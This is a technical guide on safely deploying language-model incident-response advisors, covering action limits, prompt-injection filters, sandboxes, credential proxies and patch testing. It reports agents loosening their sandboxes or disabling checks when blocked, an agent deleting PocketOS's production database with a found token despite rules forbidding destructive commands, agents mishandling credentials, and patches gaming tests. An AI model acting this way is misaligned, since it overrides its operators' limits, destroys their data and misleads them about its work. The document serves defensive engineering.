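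Some of the listed actions are risky. Deleting a file may be impossible to undo, and the script action is only as restricted as the templates it uses.

Koutidis and colleagues tested the system live with 54 alerts from three simulated attacks. The model requested 41 actions. In a password-guessing attack, all 36 of its requests correctly blocked the attacker's address. The other two attacks produced 28 alerts but only five requests, and none was fully right. In one, the model tried to kill a process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. The other four blocked an address when the scenario required disabling a misused account.

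According to Koutidis and colleagues, the system kept both kinds of error contained, but the test supports a weaker conclusion. All 41 actions were waiting for manual approval, so nothing would have run even without a validator. The validator would, by design, reject the malformed process number. But the four address blocks were well-formed requests for a permitted action, and they would have left the account usable from any other address.

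### What an input filter adds

The system also has an input filter, built with the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, that uses a language-model call to judge whether a log merely describes an attack or contains instructions from the attacker. Another call screens the model's reply for personal data and infrastructure details. Koutidis and colleagues compared the filtered version with the bare model, which also had to classify each input. Both versions used the same 14-billion-parameter model on one Apple computer.

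| | Bare model | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs recognised, out of 200 | 50 (25.0%) | 189 (94.5%) |
| Harmless log lines blocked, out of 1,000 | 0 | 1 (0.1%) |
| Median time per call | 0.31 seconds | 14.14 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of calls finished | 0.48 seconds | 27.41 seconds |

These figures measure recognition, so they do not show how many of the missed inputs would have led to a harmful action. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because one blocked line in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

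The delay comes mainly from the extra calls, since input that passes the filter requires three model calls in sequence. Koutidis and colleagues consider the delay acceptable when a person approves each action anyway, but too long for tasks such as checking a login. At the median time per call, an advisor that made 20 filtered calls during an investigation would take nearly five minutes, and the shop's customers could not pay during that time.

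Faster versions lost accuracy or helped only a little. Putting a much smaller model in front of the filter cut the median time to 0.18 seconds, but recognition fell to 58.0%. A plain text-matching check in the same position raised recognition only from 94.5% to 95.0%. On its own, the check caught all 50 inputs that used disguises such as look-alike letters, but Koutidis and colleagues had built it to reverse exactly those disguises.

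Eleven of the 200 hostile inputs still got past the filter. Ten were requests that it classified as ambiguous, and one used look-alike letters. Of the 200 inputs, 150 came directly from three public collections of *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules), and the other 50 were disguised versions of such prompts. A real attacker could get through much more often, because nobody wrote these inputs to defeat this system or revised them after a failed attempt.

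Prompt injection attacks succeed more often when attackers revise them in response to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares these adaptive attacks with fixed ones. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked the replies before delivery. This result may not carry over fully to checking repairs, because a program can recognise a known secret more easily than a bad repair. It is still a reason to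 put more effort into checking what the model requests than into judging what it reads.

A company can keep an input filter as an extra layer, but should not loosen the action list because the filter has a high detection score. Where telemetry has a regular structure, masking is the better defence because it removes an outsider's text whether or not it is hostile.

### A valid address can be the wrong machine

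Validating an argument's format does not show that its value is correct. The address 10.0.4.17 is correctly formatted whether it belongs to an attacker, the shop's payment gateway or no machine. If it belongs to the gateway, a model's request to block it could pass all three of the manager's checks and cut off the shop's payments.

The software has to compare the target of each request with an inventory, a record of the company's machines and services, their owners, and their purposes. The target should exist, belong to the system that raised the alert, and not be on the list of things the advisor must never touch. For a request to block an outside address, the software should also check the known addresses of suppliers and partners. If an alert concerns the checkout service and the advisor asks to restart the stock database, the software should send the request to a person, even though the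 database exists.

A still safer design lets the model pick its target from a short menu of resources linked to the alert, instead of typing it. This removes the vague descriptions that caused most of the trouble in Ji and colleagues' tests. The menu must be current because Kubernetes can give a program a new address when it restarts. Software should therefore look up the address just before dispatch instead of reusing one from the start of the investigation.

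A repair can be wrong even when it has the right target and a permitted value. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of language-model agents that operate simulated chemical processes, gives the example of a command that names a known controller and stays within its allowed range but hastens an emergency shutdown. In the shop, restarting the checkout service passes every check on form and target, but the cache then fills up again. Catching such errors requires evidence about what the action will do.

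### When the right repair is not on the list

Every restriction also blocks some good repairs. *OperAItor* points out that a system that rejected every command would prevent all harm from the agent but also lose its chances of recovery. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their six actions favour containment, which means stopping damage from spreading. Software patches and configuration rollbacks would need a longer list of actions or a person's approval. If the shop copied those six actions, its advisor would have no direct way to restore the old cache limit.

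If a company mostly sees familiar faults, limiting the model to a short list of actions may do almost no harm, since Qi and colleagues' fixed table did about as well as the best model after a correct diagnosis. The limit does more harm when a new release corrupts orders in a way that nobody foresaw, because the list may contain no action that helps.

The list should include a "none of these fits" option that sends the advisor's diagnosis and suggested repair to an engineer. Otherwise the model may pick the closest available action, which wastes time and can hide the fault. A record of these cases also shows which actions are missing. For example, after the third request to restore a particular setting, an engineer can add an action for it. Each addition increases what a manipulated model can do, so unused actions should be removed. An action with a free-text "command" argument defeats the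 purpose of the list because it effectively gives the model a shell.

Free-form code can still be worth allowing when a repair needs logic that single actions cannot express. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes code as offering better control flow, such as loops and conditions, and keeping track of intermediate results. However, code also brings runtime errors and the risks of running it in a sandbox. A curated set of shell commands is a middle option between code and fixed actions, but someone has to design and maintain it.

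Suppose the checkout crash left 3,000 customers charged without an order. The repair has to compare each charge with the shop's records and create only the missing orders. With fixed actions, the advisor might need thousands of separate requests. A script can do the same work in one loop, and an engineer can read the whole script before it runs.

This script doesn't have to run during the outage. The advisor can first restore the cache limit through the closed set, which lets customers pay again, and then write the script when an engineer has time to review it. The case for running new code during an incident is much stronger when no listed action can limit the damage and waiting for a careful check would do more harm than skipping it. Even then, the advisor should submit the code for policy checks and testing, and should not be able to send it directly to production. If the script proves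 useful in later incidents, engineers can turn it into a listed action with fixed code and a few typed arguments.

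## Isolating generated code and protecting credentials

The script that compares 3,000 charges with the shop's order records has to run somewhere, even if only for a test. An advisor may also write small scripts during an investigation, such as one that counts failed payments per minute in a large log. If this code runs on an engineer's laptop or on the server that hosts the advisor, it can read the same files, reach the same machines and use the same passwords as other programs there. A *sandbox* is an isolated place where generated code can run without reaching production.

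Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, used logs from a shared computing cluster at Harvard, mostly from July 2026, to study what coding agents do on ordinary accounts. When a permission error or a failed security check blocked a task, some agents opened files to every user, switched off the check or loosened their own sandbox. The researchers also counted 127 exposed API keys (passwords that one program uses with another) in three weeks. In 3.5% of commands that deleted a folder named by a variable, the variable had no value. The same mistake could make the shop's cleanup script delete receipts. Zheng and colleagues want the operating system to enforce limits beneath the agent, because a script can often have the same effect as a forbidden command.

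### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

The machine that runs a sandbox is its *host*. The core of the host's operating system is the *kernel*, and programs use *system calls* to get files, memory and network connections from it. A flaw in the kernel can give a program control of the whole machine, so sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the generated code can reach.

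A *process sandbox* runs the code as an ordinary program, but the kernel blocks some of its actions, such as opening files outside one folder. A *container* gives the code its own view of files, processes and the network, but the host's kernel still handles its system calls. A *user-space kernel*, such as gVisor, is a program that handles the code's system calls itself, so fewer of them reach the host's kernel. A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, simulates its hardware.

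| Sandbox | Shared with the host | Cost | What it may fail to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | Very low | Code that exploits a kernel flaw; anything the rules overlook |
| Container | The kernel | Low, but someone has to build and maintain an image of the software | Code that exploits a kernel flaw |
| User-space kernel | The kernel, behind an intermediary | Slower for programs that make many system calls; some build tools may not work | Code that exploits a flaw in the intermediary |
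| MicroVM | The hardware and the virtual machine monitor | A fraction of a second to start | Code that exploits a flaw in the monitor |

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends full virtualisation where possible, because agents run arbitrary code by design. It ranks gVisor above a fully shared kernel but warns that gVisor's guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

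The argument for microVMs rests on their architecture rather than on counts of escapes. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a microVM sandbox for Macs, points out that code inside the sandbox interacts only with a stripped-down kernel and would have to break through the virtual machine monitor to reach the host. The paper leaves open how a microVM compares with a well-designed process sandbox, because that depends on which attacks a company expects.

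For incident response, speed is rarely a good reason to run generated code in a sandbox that shares the host's kernel instead of in a microVM. An advisor can use one microVM for a whole incident, and NVIDIA notes that the overhead is often modest next to the time that model calls take. Speed is the usual argument for lighter sandboxes, and it is stronger when each short script gets a new microVM. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a process sandbox designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, argues that containers and microVMs can be excessive for a Python script that runs for 50. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) puts the start-up time of Firecracker, the microVM software that AWS uses to run customers' code, in the low hundreds of milliseconds. If a new microVM took 200 milliseconds to start for every 50-millisecond script, start-up would take four-fifths of the total time.

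The choice also depends on the cloud provider. According to Podala Narasimha, in late 2026 Google's managed Kubernetes service offers gVisor and Microsoft's offers lightweight virtual machines. Amazon's has no managed equivalent, so customers must install and patch the isolation software themselves.

In 2026, agents under test at several laboratories reached real systems, so a company should verify a sandbox's isolation instead of assuming it. Ghosh's open-source sandbox includes 13 checks that run on a real microVM. They confirm, among other things, that the machine has no network interface and that a secret reaches only the service it belongs to. Running them takes 28.5 seconds, so a company could repeat them after every update. Ghosh also fed the software large numbers of malformed inputs, which exposed nine problems, all since fixed. A new sandbox can evidently contain flaws even if it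 was built for hostile code.

Isolation should also protect the software that enforces the rules and keeps the logs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts this software in a second virtual machine, which the processor's hardware protects from both the agent's machine and the host. The rules and logs stay intact even if the agent takes over its own machine completely. On a development board, file performance and the delay for small network messages worsened by less than 15%, while network bandwidth fell by half or more. The lost bandwidth would hardly affect an advisor that mostly exchanges short commands and log extracts, but it would slow one that copies whole databases. Airlock is a research prototype that depends on modified firmware, so most companies cannot use it yet.

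### Files, network access, resource limits and disposal

Even a microVM protects little if it holds the shop's real receipts and has an open internet connection. It should hold only copies of what the task needs. Ghosh's software copies the project into the microVM but leaves out files that usually hold credentials, such as private keys. The code can change the copy freely. When it finishes, the changes come back as a patch, and a program on the host accepts or rejects the changes to each file before writing anything to the real project.

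The shop could give its order-matching script an export of charges and orders, without customers' names or addresses, and get back a list of missing orders. The script would need no access to the live database at this stage. If the cleanup script ran on a copy of the data directory, a wrong path would delete only copied receipts.

When a tool has to work in a real folder, NVIDIA advises blocking all writes outside the folder and any changes to the agent's configuration files inside it. Those files can contain commands that the agent software runs outside the sandbox. The operating system should enforce both rules, because a check in the agent software can inspect the first command but not what happens once that command starts another program.

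The safe default is to block all outbound network connections. Podala Narasimha applies this default to sandboxes for generated code and, for tasks that need the internet, requires a person's approval and a proxy that inspects each request and decides whether to pass it on. An *allowlist* names the only destinations the code may contact. It should use domain names instead of numeric addresses, because outside services often change their numeric addresses.

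A name on the allowlist could still lead to an internal machine, so Ghosh's proxy looks up each name itself, refuses internal addresses, and connects only to the address it has checked. If code tries to reach a destination that is not on the list, the request waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. NVIDIA warns against remembering such approvals, because a later, hostile request could reuse one that was given for a good reason.

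An allowlist controls where data can go, but not what data is sent. Ghosh acknowledges that a permitted service may pass on whatever it receives. The model provider is usually a permitted destination too, so Podala Narasimha counts anything sensitive in the prompt as data that has left the company. Removing customer details before they reach the advisor therefore protects them better than a network rule does.

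Resource limits deal with code that is faulty rather than hostile. Podala Narasimha's sample configuration allows one processor core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage, and runs the code without administrator rights. These limits keep a runaway loop from starving other programs on the machine. A time limit is also worth adding, because a stuck script would otherwise hold up the investigation. Engineers should base the limits on real tasks, because a busy night's logs could easily exceed 512 MiB and the advisor might mistake the resulting error for part of the fault.

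After the incident, software should save the script, its output and the logs, and then destroy the sandbox. A long-lived sandbox collects downloaded programs, customer data and stored passwords, which a later session could read or misuse. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or, where that is too slow, rebuilding the sandbox on a fixed schedule, such as weekly. Podala Narasimha prefers one sandbox per session and starts a few in advance so that nobody has to wait.

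### How Microsoft separated its agent from its credentials

Microsoft originally ran the Azure SRE Agent's control software, tools, credentials and generated code on the same machine. Three incidents, none involving an attack on the agent, showed Microsoft's engineers why this was a mistake. In an early test, the agent's login to a code repository expired, and the agent obtained and stored a new one without going through the control software. Another time, it uploaded a test image to a public website to extract the text, because it had no tool for reading images. It also found a customer's secret in a code repository, quoted it in its findings and saved it to its long-term memory, with a note never to use it.

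The engineers then split the system in two. A trusted runtime now contains the agent's reasoning, its policies and the software that issues credentials. Generated code and tools run in each agent's own microVM and reach the runtime only through a narrow interface. The agent can still install packages and start programs inside the microVM, but it cannot read or change the software that controls it. A boundary outside the microVM blocks all outbound traffic unless a rule permits it, so the image upload would now fail.

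Some companies isolate only the generated code and leave the agent on a machine with full credentials. Red Hat, which is building sandboxing into its AI platform, considers this a reasonable starting point for teams with an existing agent. It advises against keeping this setup if the agent can reach production, because the agent process remains exposed.

After splitting the system, Microsoft still had to protect its credentials, which was harder. The tools in the microVM have to log in to Azure, Kubernetes and code repositories, and every script that runs there can use a credential stored beside them. An allowlist doesn't protect the credential, because a thief would use it at the same services the agent needs, which the list must allow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that anyone who holds a fixed API key can use it, so the service that receives the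 key cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one.

Microsoft's solution lets the tools use credentials without holding them. Suppose the shop's advisor worked this way and wanted to save a corrected cache limit to a new branch, or separate version, of the configuration repository:

1. **The tool asks to log in.** It receives a *handle*, a string with no value anywhere else, instead of a real credential.
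2. **The request goes to a proxy outside the microVM.** The tool sends the handle along with it.
3. **The proxy checks the handle.** It must belong to the tool call now in progress, the destination must be the shop's configuration repository, the operation must be saving to that branch, and nobody may have used the handle before.
4. **The proxy adds a short-lived credential and forwards the request.** The handle stops working when the request is complete.

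The credential never enters the microVM's files or memory, the model's prompt, or the logs. An attacker who copied the handle could not use it to save changes to another repository or to repeat the same request.

Other designs use the same principle with different limits. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on agents in healthcare, places a small companion program beside each agent to hold all its keys. An audit had found credentials in start-up scripts and in files that any user could read. The companion program also limits how often the agent can send requests, where they can go and how large they can be. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes giving the agent a narrow permission to perform an action instead of the key itself. The agent cannot copy this permission or pass it on.

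The exact limits matter because a hijacked agent can still send requests through the proxy, even without access to a key. Ghosh's proxy ties each secret to particular services, but not to one operation. If the shop's payment key allowed both looking up charges and refunding them, a script in Ghosh's sandbox could do either. Microsoft's handle would allow only the operation approved for that call. This takes more work to build, because the proxy has to interpret requests to every service it protects.

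A credential proxy doesn't help when the secret is part of the data, such as a database password in a configuration file that the advisor may have good reason to read. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it. The filter can remove only what it recognises, so a password that looks like an ordinary word may get through. Microsoft has not published figures on how often its filter, handles or network rules have stopped anything, so the case for the redesign depends on its logic and the incidents that prompted it.

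### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that provides booking and payment software for car-rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page records that on 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which was stored with the hosting company Railway. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and reportedly ran Claude Opus 4.6.

Much of the story comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at Railway. It found an API token, which works like an API key, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage the company's web addresses and says he did not know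 it could also delete data. The agent sent one request, and within nine seconds the production data and the backups on the same volume were gone. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

Crane also says the agent's instructions forbade destructive commands, and he quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke. The confession is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, when asked. Crane's account is the only source for the token's original purpose, the nine seconds and the agent's reason for deleting the volume.

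Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's systems accepted the request because the token was valid. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately.

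This difference predated the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the incident. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and quotes a warning about this from the company's documentation.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited at all, but Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including tokens for a single project or environment, and says this one had the widest access possible. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the job required. A token limited to the test environment would probably have saved the production database. However, the limits Abdelwahab describes do not restrict what a token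 can do within its project or environment, so a token for managing web addresses in production might still have been able to delete a volume.

Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, as Crane confirmed on 27 April in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane's post predates the recovery, as do early news reports such as The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, which mentions only a partial backup. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. PocketOS had to work from old records until Railway recovered the data. A legal commentary on Mondaq puts the outage at more than 30 hours.

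The same week, Railway changed its API so that deleted volumes remain recoverable for 48 hours (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). This protects other customers from the same request, but not from someone using a broad token to change settings or read data.

Several of the controls in this section would not have prevented the deletion. If the agent's work included managing services at Railway, an allowlist would have permitted the connection. A sandbox that excludes typical credential files would still have exposed a token stored in an ordinary file. The most dependable protection is a token without permission to delete production data, because that limit applies wherever the agent finds the token. The company should also search its code and machines for stored tokens, cancel those that nobody needs, and replace the rest with credentials that a proxy adds to requests. It should keep backups where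 the token that can delete the data cannot reach them.

### When the permitted action is the wrong one

Like a closed action set, isolation and credential limits cannot ensure that a permitted action is the right one. Microsoft's agent had a valid route and the necessary authority when it wrongly shut down a virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly exclude the correctness of an agent's output and the misuse of permitted services from Airlock's guarantees.

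In the shop, the order-matching script might run in a microVM with no internet access and produce its list of missing orders. An engineer approves the next step, and a proxy adds a credential that can only create orders. Suppose support staff have refunded 200 of the 3,000 customers, and the script does not check for refunds. The approved step will then create 200 orders for goods that nobody has paid for, even though the microVM isolates the script, no secret leaks, and every request goes to the right service with the right credential. Testing the script beforehand on a few charges with known outcomes, including one refund, could have revealed the mistake.

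## Checking and testing generated code before release

Some mistakes in generated code show up only in a test, but software can find others without running the code. A company should start with the checks that need the fewest resources, so that a script with a missing bracket never takes up a test machine or an engineer's time.

### Checks that only read the code

A *parser* checks that code follows the grammar of its language, and a *type checker* looks for values of the wrong kind, such as text where the program needs a number. A schema does much the same for a configuration file. Passing these checks shows only that the computer can read the code, so a shell script that deletes every receipt can still pass.

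A *secret scanner* searches for strings that look like passwords or keys. It belongs early in the sequence, because a model may copy a key from a configuration file into its script, and each later step would save the key in another log.

A *dependency scanner* lists the outside packages that the code uses and looks them up in databases of known vulnerabilities. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) says that AI agents routinely call on packages that do not exist, and that attackers register those names in advance. Checking that a package exists does not protect against this, because the attacker's package does exist. The scanner should accept only packages and versions that the company has already approved. It also has to run before installation, since many package managers execute a package's code while installing it. A repair during an incident rarely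 needs a new package, so the company can send any proposal that adds one to an engineer.

### What a dry run establishes

In a *dry run*, a system processes a request without making the change. In a Kubernetes server-side dry run, the server checks the request's format, the sender's permissions and the cluster's own rules, then returns, without saving it, the configuration that would result. This catches errors that depend on the live system's rules, such as a missing permission.

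A dry run doesn't start any program, so it can't show whether a checkout service will work with a new setting or how it will behave under load. If a rollback shrinks the cache, the dry run shows the new limit but not the extra queries that will reach the database on a busy evening.

*Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (Shaikh, 2026) describes several valid changes that would break a service. One common security fix removes a program's special privileges. If the program needs one of them to open its network port, it never starts, and every service that calls it fails. Another fix blocks all outgoing traffic by default, which cuts the program off from services it depends on. Both fixes would pass a security scan, and a dry run would not reveal the outage.

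A dry run's result can go out of date, because a colleague may change the same file before the real run. Software should execute exactly the change it checked, and stop if the system has changed since then.

Shell scripts have no dry run unless someone writes one. If the model adds a "dry run" option to its own script, that option is also unchecked code, and it may follow a different path through the script than the real run does. Running the unmodified script in a sandbox on a copy of the data gives better evidence of what the script will do.

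### Comparing the planned change with the intended one

The output of a dry run is most useful when software compares it with the changes the proposal declares. Suppose the advisor proposes restoring the shop's old cache limit by rolling back the whole configuration file. The proposal declares one change, reducing the cache limit from 8 GB to 2 GB. The dry run lists two, because the older file also contains the payment provider's former address. The address change was not declared, so the software stops the proposal.

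This works only if the declaration is specific, since "fix checkout's memory problem" would fit almost any plan. It also catches only errors that make the plan differ from the declaration. If the model has misdiagnosed the fault, the two will match and both will be wrong.

### A policy rule and a plan that it rejects

Some changes are unacceptable whatever the advisor intended. *Policy as code* means writing such limits as rules that a program applies to every proposal. The following rule is in Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent. It rejects any plan that would delete a disk or a database.

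```rego
package shop.repairs

protected := {"aws_ebs_volume", "aws_db_instance"}

deny contains msg if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type in protected
    "delete" in r.change.actions
    msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [r.address])
}
```

Now the advisor proposes more disk space for the shop and writes the change for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from text files. Terraform produces a plan before it acts. This is the part about the disk that holds the receipts, slightly shortened:

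```json
{"resource_changes": [{
  "address": "aws_ebs_volume.receipts",
  "type": "aws_ebs_volume",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "before": {"size": 100, "availability_zone": "eu-west-1a"},
    "after":  {"size": 200, "availability_zone": "eu-west-1b"}
  }
}]}
```

The advisor's file was meant to double the disk's size, which AWS can do without replacing the disk. But the file also names a different availability zone (a separate group of data centres), and AWS cannot move an existing disk between zones. Terraform therefore plans to delete the disk and create an empty one. The rule finds "delete" among the planned actions and returns the message "aws_ebs_volume.receipts would be deleted".

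The rule protects only the two resource types it lists, so a plan that deleted another kind of storage would pass. An empty plan, or one in an unexpected format, would also pass because nothing in it would match the rule. The gate therefore needs a separate check that rejects unreadable plans. Engineers should keep a collection of bad plans and, after every edit to the rules, confirm that the rules still reject them.

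### Testing a code patch

None of these checks shows that a repair works. Imagine that the shop's engineers have restored the old cache limit and then find a defect in the checkout program itself. The program limits how many baskets the cache holds but ignores their size, so a few hundred very large baskets can still exhaust the memory. The advisor writes a patch, which should go through five steps:

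1. **Reproduce the fault.** A test fills the cache with large baskets and checks that memory stays below the limit.
2. **Run the test on the old code.** It must fail. If it passes, it does not reproduce the fault, and a pass on the new code would mean nothing.
3. **Run the test on the patched code.** It must now pass.
4. **Run the regression suite.** These are the existing tests of everything else that the program does.
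5. **Search for failures that nobody has thought of.** *Fuzzing* feeds the program large numbers of random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes. A *differential test* gives two versions of the program the same inputs and compares what they do.

In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies and benchmarks, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to report reproduction-test and regression-suite results separately. A patch to an online shop's basket can pass the reproduction test but break the shop's discounts. A patch can also pass both sets of tests but fix only part of the fault if the reproduction test contains only one example.

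Fuzzing doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance, because a crash is nearly always wrong. Wu and colleagues cite Opad, a tool that looks only for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had classed as *overfitted*, meaning that they passed the tests used to accept them but were still wrong. But in the same study, a correct patch triggered an older, unrelated defect, so a crash does not always mean the patch is wrong.

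Researchers often use differential tests to compare a patch with the developers' own fix. During a live incident there is no such fix, so the shop would compare the patched program with the old one. Both should calculate the same totals from the same recorded baskets and differ only in memory use. An engineer would investigate any other difference.

The software that runs the tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which models fix real issues in open-source Python projects. Wu and colleagues report that correcting the program that reads its test logs changed the verdict on 64 patches in one part of the benchmark and on 79 in another, overlapping part. In an older system for repairing PHP, the patched interpreter helped judge its own tests. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) ties each verdict to the exact version of the code, the version of the test program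 and the environment in which the test ran. Under that rule, if the advisor changes one line after the tests, the old verdict no longer applies.

### Tests written by the same model

An advisor that can write a patch can also write the tests for it, and it will usually report that they pass. But the same misunderstanding can shape both. For example, a model might wrongly attribute a crash to the number of baskets, patch the program to hold fewer of them, and test it with 1,000 small baskets. The patch would pass, but one customer's 500-item basket would still take up as much memory as before.

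In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured how often patches that pass a model's own tests fail the developers' tests. The same model wrote the patches and tests for 449 tasks without seeing the developers' tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the model's tests (21.8%) failed the developers' tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) did. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

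Letting the model revise its work until the tests passed made the results less trustworthy. Claude's first patch had failed the generated tests in 220 tasks. Revision turned 22 of those failures into passes, but 14 of the 22 still failed the developers' tests. Hiding the tests and telling the model only whether it had passed did not solve the problem. Under that arrangement 14 patches got through, and 8 of them were wrong. A company should keep some tests back until the advisor has finished. Any test the advisor has already used should count as part of development.

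The order in which a model writes code and tests also matters. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) gave five models programming tasks, collected faulty solutions and asked the models for tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step about the code did not close the gap. Both rates are low partly because the researchers discarded faults that were easy to expose, so the difference between the rates is more informative than either one.

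*Coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, did not reveal the problem, averaging over 95% for every model in both conditions. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains why: a test with a wrong expectation passes on the faulty code and covers it, so an evaluation based on passing and coverage gives the bad test a high score. Such a test can do lasting harm in a regression suite because it will fail once the code is correctly fixed.

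Better inputs alone do not solve this. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received inputs known to trigger the faults and a description of the intended behaviour. Even after correction, their test suites detected at most about 30% of the faults. The hard part is evidently stating what the program should have done. Adding more models as reviewers may not help either, because, as Krentsel and colleagues point out, reviewing agents cannot remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

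The shop can still use generated tests if a model writes them in a new session from the requirement ("the cache never uses more than 2 GB"), without access to the patch. An engineer should check the expected results. Regression tests that engineers wrote before the incident are stronger evidence, because the model's diagnosis did not influence them.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Krentsel and colleagues describe an extreme case of overfitting. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. Its version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test. The benchmark used predictable values, and the agent's code recalculated them on demand instead of storing them.

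*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines patches by three tools on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks. The benchmark accepts a patch if it passes the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the test files in each project on 877 accepted patches, 68 patches failed at least one test that the developers' own fix passed.

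This is the source of the 7.8% cited in later work. It is a share of the patches that the benchmark had already accepted, although the paper's abstract calls it a share of "all patches" and Fu and colleagues repeat that description. The same patches make up 4.5% of all 1,500 attempts. The 7.8% is more useful to a company because it estimates how many bad patches would get past a test run that covers only the files nearest to the fault. A company can remedy this by running the whole suite.

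Even the full test suite misses some errors. Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests to reveal differences in behavior between a patch and the developers' fix. They found differences in 260 of the 877 patches, and 215 of those had passed the full suite. One patch was meant to fix a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, which in a certain mode wrongly rejected ordinary points for having imaginary coordinates. The patch removed the error by switching off the check in that mode. It passed the benchmark's tests, but the library now accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

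However, a difference does not prove that a patch is wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 differing patches by hand and found that 22 were wrong and 4 were right. The other 51 remained uncertain, often because the issue did not specify what should happen. Assuming the sample is representative, they estimate that about 11% of accepted patches are wrong.

Stronger tests catch more faulty patches. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Wu and colleagues added tests to the same benchmark and found that the new suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had previously passed. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47% had faulty logic and 35% handled the main case but missed others. Such tests can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is correct, as *Decided or Open?* (2026) stresses.

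Stronger tests can also reject good patches. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the new tests required some detail peculiar to the developers' fix, and the researchers had to revise or remove them. Wu and colleagues cite another experiment that used generated tests to filter candidate fixes. 47.8% of the fixes that passed were good, but the tests also rejected four-fifths of the good ones. During an outage, each wrongly rejected repair wastes time, so an engineer should look at the failed test before discarding the patch.

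Maintainers judge code on more than whether it passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the reviewers' own inconsistency, as they accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already adopted. Some rejections concerned style, which matters less in an emergency repair, but others concerned patches that broke other code or did not fix the issue. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to comments, so the result is better evidence of the tests' limits than of what current models can do.

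### Security fixes that satisfy the scanner

The best reproduction test for a security flaw is the attack itself, which must succeed against the old version of the program and fail against the new one. Testing one attack may not be enough to show that the flaw is fixed. Shaikh cites research in which maliciously written bug reports led repair agents to produce patches that passed every test but remained exploitable. The shop should therefore treat outside bug reports like any other untrusted input.

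Reported success rates for automated security repair depend heavily on how researchers check the repairs. LLMSecConfig, a system that corrects insecure Kubernetes configurations, had a reported success rate of 94% on 1,000 real configuration files. According to Shaikh, its validation compared the patches with resource schemas, which define what a valid file looks like.

Under Shaikh's stricter standard, a patch had to clear the security scanner's finding without breaking the service's existing connections or access. The test system imitated a healthcare provider's, with 36 deployed services and 31 planted flaws. For 25 of the flaws, a correct fix usually required a fact about the running system, such as which services call each other or where a password is stored. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to fix each flaw with and without such facts.

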